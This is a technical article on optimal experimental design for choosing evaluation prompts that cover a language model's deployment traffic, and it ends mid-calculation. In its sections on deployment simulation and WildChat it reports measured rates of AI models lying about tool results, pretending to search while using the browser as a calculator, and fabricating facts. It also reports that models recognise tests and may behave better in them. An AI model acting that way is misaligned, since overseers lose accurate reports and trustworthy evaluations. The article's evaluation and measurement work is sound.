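# Optimal experimental design for choosing evaluation prompts that cover a deployment distribution

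## What does it mean for a small set of prompts to cover deployment?

Optimal experimental design is a branch of statistics for choosing a limited number of measurements that give the most precise estimates. Here, each measurement consists of giving a language model a prompt and grading its answer. A model in public use receives millions of prompts, but an evaluator can often run or grade only a few hundred. Whether those few hundred support a conclusion about the millions depends on the conclusion and on how the evaluator picks the prompts.

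Published benchmarks often leave unclear what their items cover. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, treating each benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their items, while 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to get and 27.0% did so in part. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. One example in the paper is a benchmark that reuses questions from the AIME, a mathematics competition that pupils sit without calculators. The questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, and rerunning the benchmark would not reveal this gap. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the general point that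 a benchmark can produce the same score every time and still leave out part of what it should measure.

### Terms

The deployment distribution P is the probability distribution of inputs the model will receive in use. An input x may be a one-line question or a whole conversation. The behaviour function f(x) is the expected score, or the probability of a given behaviour, when the model receives x. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same input can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. If the behaviour is failure, f(x) = 0.2 means the model fails on x about one time in five.

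An evaluator rarely has the deployment distribution P itself and instead works from a candidate pool, a large finite set of N prompts such as a month of logged traffic. How faithfully the pool represents P is a separate problem. The evaluator picks n prompts from the pool to form an evaluation suite, which the model runs and a grader scores. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same arrangement for image classifiers, with N images from P and money to label n of them, where n is far smaller than N.

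A design is a rule or set of weights that determines how much of the budget goes to each prompt or kind of prompt. Many designs need a feature map φ, which turns a prompt into a vector, such as a text embedding (a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text) or a set of category labels for language and topic. These designs can spread prompts only across differences that φ records. A coverage claim is a statement that results on the suite support conclusions about all of P, together with the assumptions that justify it. "The suite contains prompts from every topic" is not yet a coverage claim, because it does not specify which quantity the evaluator has estimated or how large the error may be.

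The limit on n can come from either of two costs. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) separates the cost of running the system on a task from the cost of grading the result. When a program can grade the answers, the money goes on running the system. Putting a single model through HELM, a large benchmark suite, can cost $9,337 in API credits. Agents, which work through a task in many steps, can also be expensive to run. *EarlyEval* (2026) gives a cost of several hundred dollars for one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, and more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models on SWE-bench Multimodal. In logged traffic, the answers already exist, so only grading costs money. An evaluator who pays only for grading can look at the model's answers across the whole pool before deciding which ones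 to grade, whereas one who pays for each run has to choose using the prompts alone.

### Three targets

Suppose 90% of the requests an assistant receives are ordinary and 10% are unusual. The assistant fails on 1% of the ordinary requests and 20% of the unusual ones. The evaluator does not know these failure rates and can test at most 400 prompts. The evaluator might want to learn at least three things.

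One is the mean of f over P, here the overall failure rate:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

This number tells an operator to expect about 29 failures per thousand requests. It says almost nothing about who suffers them.

Another target is the mean of f in the worst-served group. In the example, that group is the unusual requests, and its mean is 20%, about seven times the overall rate. This target requires a list of groups, and a different list can have a different worst group. The evaluator also has to find the worst group from noisy estimates, and a group can look bad by chance. If ten groups of 40 prompts each all have a true failure rate of 3%, the chance that at least one group shows three or more failures, an apparent rate of 7.5% or higher, is about 71%. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) reports related problems in work that tunes prompts to raise the score of the lowest-scoring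 group. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, the apparent gain was within the range of chance. On a multilingual toxicity dataset, the lowest-scoring group changed, which hid a real improvement on Amharic.

The most demanding target is f(x) at every input. Two quite different assistants fit the description above. In the first, every unusual request has a 20% risk of failure. In the second, one unusual request in five fails on every run and the rest never fail. Both assistants have the same overall mean and group means, and collecting one answer per prompt from a random suite isn't enough to distinguish them, since about eight of the 40 or so unusual prompts fail either way. But a user with one particular unusual request faces a 20% risk of failure with the first assistant, while with the second that request either always fails or never does.

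A suite of 400 prompts is too small to measure f(x) at every input. Nine yes-or-no features are enough to divide prompts into 512 kinds, more than the suite has prompts. To infer anything about f at an untested input, the evaluator has to assume some connection between that input and the tested ones, for example that prompts with similar features have similar failure rates. Estimating a mean over P doesn't require such an assumption if the evaluator draws the prompts at random.

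### Simple random sampling and its error

In a simple random sample every prompt in the pool has the same chance of selection. The natural estimate of the overall failure rate is then the share of failures in the suite. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of an evaluation as draws from a larger, unseen population of questions and gives the standard error of the mean score as the square root of Var(s)/n, where Var(s) is the variance of a single score s. When scores are 0 or 1 and the true rate is p, this becomes

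standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

With p = 0.029 and n = 400, the standard error is 0.0084, or 0.84 percentage points. The usual approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a typical suite would estimate the failure rate to within about 1.6 points. That may be good enough for the overall rate, but the same suite is much less informative about the unusual requests.

| Requests | Share of traffic | True failure rate | Expected prompts in the suite | Expected failures | Standard error |
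|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 1% | 360 | 3.6 | 0.52 points |
| Unusual | 10% | 20% | 40 | 8 | 6.3 points |
| All | 100% | 2.9% | 400 | 11.6 | 0.84 points |

A 95% interval for the unusual requests is roughly 8% to 32%. The number of unusual prompts also varies randomly between draws, with a standard deviation of 6, so one draw may contain 30 and the next 50.

The interval above rests on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores follows a bell curve approximately. With only a dozen failures the approximation is rough. Hoeffding's inequality avoids it. For independent scores between 0 and 1, the form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives for sums becomes, after division by n,

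P( |estimate − true mean| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives t = √( ln 40 / 2n ), which is 6.8 points for 400 prompts, about four times as wide as the interval from the standard error. The inequality holds at every sample size and for every distribution of scores in the range, but it does not account for the small variance that results from failures being uncommon. For the 40 unusual prompts alone, it allows an error of 21 points, which is too wide to be informative.

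Neither formula contains a term for the prompts themselves. A prompt may be thousands of words long and differ from others in many ways, but only the grader's score for the answer, a number between 0 and 1, enters the average. *Independent Monte Carlo* derives the same result for averages of any function: the variance of the average is the variance of one value divided by n, whatever the dimension of the input. The sample has to draw from each region of the prompt space about as often as P does, which random selection does on average, but it does not have to fill the space.

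The size of the pool hardly affects the standard error. When n prompts are sampled without replacement from a pool of N, the variance formula in Fogliato et al. includes an extra factor of 1 − n/N, which is 0.9996 for 400 prompts out of a million. The standard error depends much more on n, though halving it takes four times as many prompts.

All of this depends on random selection, but conversations often reach human graders because a user complained or a filter flagged them. Kawano and colleagues simulated this with PRISM, a dataset in which users rated every response they received from a language model. They sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others, then computed averages as if the sample were random. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true average well under 95% of the time. The bias persisted as the sample grew, because a larger sample selected the same way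 narrows the interval without correcting the average.

### Noise from prompts and noise from answers

The score of a suite can vary because the evaluator might have drawn other prompts, and because the model might have given other answers to the same prompts. Miller splits the variance of the mean accordingly. If the model answers each prompt K times and the evaluator averages the scores,

variance of the estimate = ( Var(f(x)) + average answer variance / K ) / n.

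The term Var(f(x)) measures how much prompts differ in their failure probability, and re-running them does not reduce it. Miller considers a case where the questions' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

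The benefit of running each prompt more than once differs between the two hypothetical assistants. One has a 20% risk of failure on every unusual request and a 1% risk on every ordinary one. About 88% of the variance then comes from randomness in its answers, and very many runs per prompt would reduce the standard error from 0.84 to about 0.28 points. For the other, each prompt either always fails or never does, so all the variance comes from the choice of prompts and repetition gains nothing. If the total number of runs is fixed and a new prompt takes no more resources than a repeated one, using new prompts estimates the mean at least as well as repeating old ones.

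Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that answer noise typically exceeds question noise across many benchmarks. But this finding concerns differences between two models on the same questions, where shared difficulty partly cancels out, so it does not directly apply to the failure rate of one model. Wang also warns against treating the spread between repeated runs of one benchmark as the total error, since those runs reuse the same questions.

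Whether to count prompt noise depends on the claim. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" as performance across the broader population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the uncertainty from which questions happened to be chosen. A coverage claim needs these wider intervals, and the population must be P.

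### Worst-case uncertainty and worst-case behaviour

Worst-case uncertainty is the largest uncertainty about f(x) at any deployment input, or about the mean of f in any group. It reflects what the evaluator knows, so it can be small even when the model behaves badly. If the evaluator had drawn 200 unusual prompts instead of about 40, the standard error for that group would have dropped from 6.3 to 2.8 points, but the assistant would still fail on a fifth of unusual requests. Conversely, a model may be faultless in a language that the suite omits, but the evaluator would have no evidence of it.

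Worst-case behaviour is the highest failure probability on any request. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate behaviour probability for each prompt in a benchmark from repeated runs, then reports the mean, the minimum and the number of prompts above a chosen threshold. On 100 harmful requests, for example, the minimum refusal probability shows how the model does on the one it handles worst, but the model could do worse on a request outside those 100. A failure that affects one request in 100,000 will most likely not appear among 400 random prompts.

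### Alternatives to a simple random sample

Optimal design assumes a model, often linear, that links f(x) to the features φ(x), and picks the prompts that make the model's coefficients or predictions most precise. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses optimal design criteria to decide which comparisons between language models to label under a fixed budget.

Stratified sampling divides the pool into strata, such as ordinary and unusual requests, and draws at random within each. This lets the evaluator decide how many unusual requests the suite contains.

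Coreset methods choose a small, possibly weighted subset to represent the whole pool. One such method chooses prompts so that every prompt in the pool is close to a selected prompt in feature space.

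## Where does the deployment distribution come from?

Simple random sampling, optimal design, stratified sampling and coreset methods all pick prompts from a candidate pool, so any guarantee they give applies only to that pool. Suppose unusual requests make up 10% of real traffic but only 5% of the pool. The assistant from the earlier example fails on 1% of ordinary requests and 20% of unusual ones, so its estimated failure rate would be 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95% instead of 2.9%, and drawing more prompts from the same pool would not remove this bias.

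Nobody can sample P before a model's release, because P describes requests that users have not sent yet. Evaluators instead use logs of conversations with an earlier model, public collections of chats, and prompts that people or language models write for testing. Q denotes the distribution of prompts in whichever source the evaluator uses.

### From Q to P

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a clean result on Q puts no limit on the failure rate under P. Suppose the model fails on every prompt in some region A of the prompt space and nowhere else. Its failure rate under Q is Q(A), the share of test prompts that fall in A, and its failure rate under P is P(A). Q(A) can be close to 0 while P(A) is close to 1. For example, A could be all requests in one language, which makes up one in 10,000 test prompts but 90% of real requests. A random suite of 400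 test prompts then has a 96% chance of containing none in that language, so the model will probably pass every test and then fail on 90% of real requests.

The evaluator therefore needs an assumption that links the two distributions. One that works is that no kind of prompt is more than c times as common under P as under Q. Since f is never negative, it follows that

mean of f under P ≤ c × mean of f under Q.

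With c = 5, a failure rate of at most 1% on the test distribution means a rate of at most 5% in deployment. In the language example, c is 9,000, so the bound is useless. One could instead assume that the share of any set of prompts differs by at most d between P and Q. Because f lies between 0 and 1, the two failure rates then also differ by at most d.

The scores on the suite cannot confirm either assumption, since both concern prompts outside it. Both also require f(x) to be the same in the test as in use, which it is not if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

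### Prompts written for testing

Kaur also measured how far two well-known safety benchmarks, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400 prompts), are from ordinary chat. Both contain prompts meant to draw harmful answers from a model. For ordinary chat, Kaur used 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats. Kaur represented the texts in two ways. TF-IDF describes a text by its words and gives rare words more weight. A sentence embedding from a small neural network can also register similar meanings in different words.

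| Average similarity | TF-IDF | Sentence embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Between prompts within the benchmarks | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between benchmark prompts and chat queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The benchmark prompts are thus more than three times as similar to one another as to the chat queries under either representation. These averages alone don't prove that the benchmarks lie outside normal traffic. Chat covers so many subjects that two random chat queries may also have little in common, and a benchmark about one subject would look self-similar wherever it lay. Kaur therefore confirmed the separation with two distances between whole distributions, the sliced Wasserstein distance and the maximum mean discrepancy. The distances between benchmarks ranged from 0.014 to 0.022, and the distances from the benchmarks to the chat queries ranged from 0.014 to 0.020. The two benchmarks are about as far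 from each other as from ordinary chat, so passing both is not much better evidence about ordinary chat than passing one.

Besides ordinary chat, real traffic includes requests for help with harmful projects and deliberate attacks, some in code or disguised as role-play. Kaur points out that an adversarial benchmark could be far from everyday questions but close to real attacks, as its designers intend. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

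Developers also build difficult test sets from real conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one such set, built around cases that the company's existing models did not yet handle well, and warns that error rates on this set do not represent average traffic. For example, GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, failed 21% of the company's challenging prompts on harassment. In production, about 63 of every 100,000 of its replies broke the harassment rules, a rate more than 300 times lower. Challenging prompts help developers find failures and check whether a new model fixes them, but they don't show how often users send such requests.

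### Public chat collections

Two public collections contain about a million real conversations each. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models, to anyone who agreed to the publication of their chats. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, ran a free website where visitors could talk to one model or compare two side by side. Neither service asked users to register. The collections differ a good deal, as figures from Zhao and colleagues show:

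| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| English share of turns | 53% | 78% |
| Chinese share of turns | 13% | 2.5% |
| Mean length of a user's message, in tokens | 296 | 70 |
| User turns that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged | 6.1% | 3.1% |

If a model failed only on requests that the moderation tool flags, and was equally likely to fail on each of them, its failure rate would be about twice as high on WildChat as on LMSYS-Chat-1M, and each rate would be correct for its own dataset.

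The subjects differ too. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for browsing chat logs, shows a cluster of WildChat conversations in which people wrote prompts for the image generator Midjourney, while LMSYS-Chat-1M has a cluster about chemistry. Zheng and colleagues found clusters of near-identical prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M that scripts may have submitted in batches, and they caution that the mix of topics might not match real use.

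The distribution of prompts in a chat log depends partly on who used the service. Zhao and colleagues expect that most WildChat users had some connection to the IT community, that people from the Reddit forums where the link circulated are overrepresented, and that anonymity attracted more toxic conversations. One jailbreak prompt, written to make the model ignore its safety rules, appears 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, counted by IP address. A simple random sample of conversations would give each of those users, on average, about 18 times the weight of someone who contributed one conversation.

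*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M as evaluation sessions, in which users probe and compare models and tend to start with adversarial or explicit prompts. This complicates Kaur's comparison, which treats the same collection as ordinary use, because prompts from people with everyday tasks may be even further from AdvBench and HarmBench than the 9,089 queries were.

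Both collections are also old. LMSYS-Chat-1M stops in August 2023 and the original WildChat in May 2024. A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but its later months have huge spikes in daily conversations, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only the data from before September 2024 to avoid activity that its authors believe is mostly non-conversational. Both collections contain only text chats from free public websites, so they are of almost no use to an evaluator who cares about uploaded files, a company's internal use, or agents that edit code and call other programs.

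### Replaying an earlier model's traffic

A developer with its own logs can get much closer to P. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method called deployment simulation:

1. Take a uniform random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
2. Delete the model's last reply from each, which leaves a prefix: everything up to the point where the model has to answer.
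3. Have the new model write the reply.
4. Let an automated grader check each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.

In this report's notation, the prefix is the input x, and the forecast estimates the mean of f from a simple random sample of last month's traffic, which stands in for P. After release, the developer can measure the real rate and compare it with the forecast.

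The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and four reasoning models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine were forms of misalignment or test awareness, such as lying about the results of a tool. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically come out as about 15 or about 7. Some errors were much larger. The forecasts for GPT-5.4, which came from replaying GPT-5.2's conversations, include good and bad examples:

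| Behaviour (rate per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast for its rate was too low by a factor of 21 and predicted a decrease when the rate tripled. But for lying about tools, the simulation predicted the threefold increase almost exactly.

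Often a developer mainly wants to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the researchers' forum post, reports how often each method predicted the direction of change correctly for behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. There were only 13 such cases. Deployment simulation got 12 right (92%) and the challenging prompts seven (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six errors concerned extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the test set could not show a change. Over all 27 cases that both methods covered, including those where the rate barely changed, the simulation was right 20 times (74%) and the challenging prompts 16 times (59%).

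A harder baseline to beat is the simplest forecast, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Before GPT-5.4's release, the researchers registered a prediction that their simulation method would beat this baseline across the 20 behaviours, but it did not. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the counts they later observed. The original forecasts did slightly worse than the old rates (p = 0.64). A revised set, which they registered after the release but before looking at the outcomes, did better, but not significantly (p = 0.20). They then corrected two mistakes, one of which had made the old rate for fabricated facts look far too low, and the simulation again did slightly worse than the baseline (p = 0.66). It was closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours but did much worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

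OpenAI emphasises that the simulation is more accurate than the old rates among behaviours that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. That selection puts the baseline at a disadvantage, because the old rate is then wrong by at least that factor in every case. The developer also can't make the selection until after release, when it learns which behaviours changed. The evidence supports using the simulation as a warning of large changes. It gives less reason to prefer the simulated rate to last month's rate for a behaviour picked in advance.

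The method needs far more than a few hundred prompts. At the rate observed for GPT-5.4, a random suite of 400 prefixes would contain 0.14 cases of calculator hacking on average, and OpenAI does not expect even its own samples to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Designers of a small suite can still use the logs as a realistic pool of candidate prompts.

The pool still has gaps. OpenAI used only ChatGPT traffic, which leaves out the businesses and programs that reach its models through the API. It also excluded users who opted out of having their data used to improve its models. A conversation about an uploaded file is hard to replay unless the developer has kept the file. Attackers appear in the logs, but they were attacking the previous model and may change their methods for the next one.

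### Shifted traffic and unfaithful test conditions

A forecast can be wrong because users send different requests after the release, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions in which the model works. To isolate the effect of the conditions, the researchers replayed a released model's own conversations with that same model. Because the prefixes and the model were identical to those in production, any difference in rates came from the replay, apart from chance. To isolate the effect of shifted requests, they compared forecasts from the previous model's prefixes with forecasts from the prefixes that users sent to the new model.

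Unfaithful conditions accounted for much of the error, especially the largest misses. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that ran the replays and the software that serves ChatGPT, and they have since fixed it. Tools are a more fundamental problem because a web search can return something new an hour later, and an agent's next step may depend on files it changed ten steps earlier. For such tasks the input x includes the state of the tools, so two runs with the same text can start from different inputs.

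Traffic also changes over time. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though the most changeable behaviours varied more between models. New tools, world events and the time of year can change what people ask. Using more recent logs reduces the error, and an evaluator who knows how the mix of prompts has changed can also reweight the results.

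For agents, OpenAI had another language model simulate the tools' responses so that an unreleased model could not touch live systems. OpenAI tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. A separate model compared a real and a simulated continuation of each session and tried to identify the real one. At first, it mistook the simulation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator also had the original session, the code as it was at the time, records of earlier tool responses and read-only access to outside services.

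OpenAI still uses this approach. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Applying this result to outside customers assumes that they give the agent similar work.

Another advantage of replayed conversations over written tests is that models rarely recognise them as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluation, it labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as evaluation. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of traditional test sets that way, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use, and choosing different prompts from a recognisable pool would not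 correct for that. Some cues also occur in real use. A reply in the discussion under *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* mentions tools that return errors and files that have changed since the model last read them, both of which can lead a model to remark that it may be in a test.

### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

Outside evaluators do not have ChatGPT's logs, so Sheahan and Carroll tried the same method with WildChat in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026). They had five OpenAI models answer about 100,000 WildChat prefixes, graded the replies on 19 behaviours, and compared how often each behaviour appeared with its rate in production. The WildChat conversations were two to three years older than the traffic they were meant to represent.

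On the GPT-5-series models, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private logs. In Sheahan and Carroll's larger comparison, 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the true rate, so a forecast of 10 in 100,000 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 in 100,000. The forecasts can still separate common failures from rare ones, because the behaviours' rates ranged over four orders of magnitude. They are much less useful for choosing between two similar models. When used to predict which of two GPT-5-series models would show less of a given behaviour, the WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

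The errors were about 37 times as large for six of the behaviours as for the rest. These six have the most to do with agents and tools, such as promising to work in the background or misreporting what a tool returned. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user turns, and 3% were a single greeting. Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning, which the grader used to judge some kinds of misalignment, but hiding it raised the average error on those behaviours only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

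Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from four companies by how often an OpenAI model, acting as judge, found any misaligned behaviour in their replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. They compared this ranking with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs among the 11 models they had in common. So a synthetic test set that isn't meant to represent real traffic can rank models much as real chats do. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but do not know which is right. WildChat may pick up a general tendency that also shows in high-stakes situations, or Petri's overall score may largely reflect ordinary faults such as poor handling of uncertainty. In either case, the agreement is only about the order of the models and doesn't give a failure rate for any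 of them.

Sheahan and Carroll could check the WildChat rates only against ChatGPT's traffic, and WildChat comes from conversations with older ChatGPT models. An evaluator who uses WildChat to estimate failure rates for another company's model has to assume that its prompts resemble that company's traffic about as well as they resemble ChatGPT's.

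## How does optimal design choose prompts?

Optimal design chooses which n prompts to run from the candidate pool by comparing how uncertain each prediction would be after running different suites. The evaluator can calculate this uncertainty for any given suite under the assumed model of f(x).

### The linear model

The usual assumption is that f is linear in the features:

f(x) = φ(x)·β, and score = f(x) + noise.

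Here φ(x) lists the d features of prompt x, β lists d unknown coefficients, and φ(x)·β is the sum of each feature times its coefficient. One feature is normally the constant 1, whose coefficient is the intercept. If another feature is 1 for French prompts and 0 for all others, its coefficient is how much French changes the failure probability. The noise is independent between runs, with mean zero and the same variance σ² for every prompt.

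After running and grading prompts x₁ to xₙ, the evaluator estimates β by least squares, which finds the coefficients with the smallest total squared difference between scores and predictions. The precision of the estimate depends on the information matrix:

M = φ(x₁)φ(x₁)ᵀ + … + φ(xₙ)φ(xₙ)ᵀ.

Each term is a d × d table containing the product of every pair of features of one prompt. If y₁ to yₙ are the scores, the least-squares estimate is M⁻¹ times the sum of the vectors φ(xᵢ)yᵢ. That sum has covariance matrix σ²M, so the estimate has covariance matrix M⁻¹(σ²M)M⁻¹ = σ²M⁻¹. The prediction at any prompt x is φ(x) times the estimated coefficients, which gives

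prediction variance at x = σ² φ(x)ᵀM⁻¹φ(x).

The variance is smaller when the suite contains more prompts with features similar to those of x. The formula applies equally to prompts outside the suite.

The scores do not appear in this formula. The noise variance σ² does, but it multiplies every prediction variance by the same factor, so it does not affect which suite is best. *Optimal Experimental Design for the Polynomial Maximization Method* (2026) makes the same point about all the standard criteria. The evaluator can therefore choose the whole suite before running the model, which is useful when each run costs money, and reuse it for several models.

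The matrix M has an inverse only if the suite contains at least d prompts with linearly independent feature vectors. A text embedding can have more than a thousand coordinates, too many to fit with 400 prompts. The evaluator can compress the embedding into fewer coordinates, or assume in advance that the coefficients are probably small. This assumption replaces M by M + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is larger when the evaluator is more confident in the assumption. *Near-Optimal Discrete Optimization for Experimental Design* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2017) recommends this version when the budget is close to the number of features. Adding λI always makes the variance finite, but for features that do not vary across the suite, that variance comes entirely from the assumption.

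### Six criteria

One suite may give better predictions for French prompts and another for requests about code. To rank them, the evaluator needs a criterion that reduces M⁻¹ to a single number.

| Criterion | Quantity to minimise | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| D | determinant of M⁻¹ | volume of the joint confidence region for the coefficients |
| A | trace of M⁻¹ | sum of the coefficients' variances |
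| E | largest eigenvalue of M⁻¹ | variance of the least certain combination of coefficients, among combinations of unit length |
| G | largest φ(x)ᵀM⁻¹φ(x) in the pool | largest prediction variance |
| I (also called V) | average φ(x)ᵀM⁻¹φ(x) over the pool | average prediction variance |
| c | cᵀM⁻¹c for a chosen vector c | variance of one quantity, c·β |

D-, A- and E-optimality aim for precise estimates of the coefficients, so they suit an evaluator who wants to know what makes a model fail. A and E depend on the units of the features, so measuring prompt length in thousands of tokens instead of tokens can change the best suite. Changing the units does not affect the best suite under D, G or I. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* uses an A-optimal rule as its main labelling rule, because the aim is a short confidence interval for each language model's score separately, and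 offers a D-optimal rule for readers who care about all the scores jointly.

The three targets for a suite correspond to the remaining criteria. Under the linear model, the overall mean of f is φ̄·β, where φ̄ is the average feature vector over P, so c-optimality with c = φ̄ gives the most precise estimate. For the mean of a single group, c is the group's average feature vector. To estimate every group mean precisely, an evaluator can minimise the largest variance among the group mean estimates, which is G-optimality applied to groups instead of prompts. G-optimality over prompts is the criterion for estimating f(x) at every input. I-optimality is a compromise that gives precise predictions for typical prompts but can leave rare ones uncertain.

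The assistant with 90% ordinary and 10% unusual requests shows how far the criteria can disagree. Let the two features indicate which group a prompt belongs to, and suppose the noise variance is the same in both. With 400 prompts, the best suites and their variances, in multiples of σ²/400, are:

| Criterion | Ordinary prompts | Unusual prompts | Variance of overall mean | Average prediction variance | Largest prediction variance |
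|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c (overall mean) | 360 | 40 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| I | 300 | 100 | 1.12 | 1.60 | 4.00 |
| G | 200 | 200 | 1.64 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The c-optimal suite has the same proportions as the traffic. The G-optimal suite, which is also D-, A- and E-optimal here, splits the budget equally regardless of traffic shares. Its largest variance is a fifth of the c-optimal suite's, but its variance in the overall mean is 64% higher.

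### Why D-optimal designs are also G-optimal

Write w(x) for prompt x's share of the budget, so that the weights add up to 1. Let M(w) be the weighted sum of the matrices φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ, and let

v(x) = φ(x)ᵀM(w)⁻¹φ(x).

The prediction variance at x is then σ²v(x)/n. In 1960, the statisticians Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that three statements about a design are equivalent. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives them in this form:

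1. The design maximises the determinant of M(w), so it is D-optimal.
2. The design minimises the largest v(x), so it is G-optimal.
3. The largest v(x) equals d.

The features must be linearly independent and lie in a closed, bounded set, such as any finite pool. The third statement means that the largest prediction variance under the best design is exactly σ²d/n.

Under any design, the average of v(x) over the design's own prompts, weighted by w, is the trace of M(w)⁻¹M(w). This product is the d × d identity matrix, so the average is d. The maximum of v(x) is at least the average, so no design can bring the maximum below d.

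The other part is to show that the largest v(x) under the D-optimal design is d. Suppose the evaluator shifts a small share of the budget to some prompt x, taking it proportionally from all the others. The logarithm of the determinant then changes at the rate v(x) − d. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) also uses this derivative in its proof. If any prompt had v(x) above d, shifting budget to it would increase the determinant, and the design would not be D-optimal. So under a D-optimal design v(x) is at most d everywhere. It equals d at every prompt the design uses, because the average over those prompts is d. Conversely, if v(x) is at most d everywhere, no small shift can improve the design, and the design is D-optimal because the logarithm of the determinant is a concave function of the weights.

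The prompt with the most uncertain prediction is also the one whose answer would shrink the confidence region most. So when no prompt's answer would shrink the region much further, no prompt is badly predicted.

The theorem lets an evaluator who wants a G-optimal design maximise the determinant, which is easier than minimising a maximum directly. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) does this to choose questions to ask people about their preferences. The theorem also lets the evaluator check any proposed design without computing the optimum. For example, if the largest v(x) in the pool is 1.1d, the worst-case variance is at most 10% above the lowest possible value.

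### Two examples

Suppose the only feature besides the intercept is prompt length, on a scale from −1 for the shortest prompt to 1 for the longest. If half the suite has length −1 and half has length 1, M(w) is the identity matrix and v(x) = 1 + x². The largest value of v(x) is 2, which equals the number of features including the intercept, so by the theorem this design is D- and G-optimal. The largest prediction variance is 2σ²/n, at the shortest and longest prompts.

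If the suite instead has lengths spread evenly from −1 to 1, v(x) = 1 + 3x² and the worst variance is 4σ²/n. This suite needs twice as many prompts to match the optimal one at the ends. Both suites have a variance of σ²/n in the middle, but the optimal suite has no prompts of medium length, so its estimate there depends entirely on f being a straight line.

Now take d = 50 features, n = 500 prompts and σ = 0.5. The best possible worst-input standard deviation is

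σ√(d/n) = 0.5 × √(50/500) ≈ 0.16,

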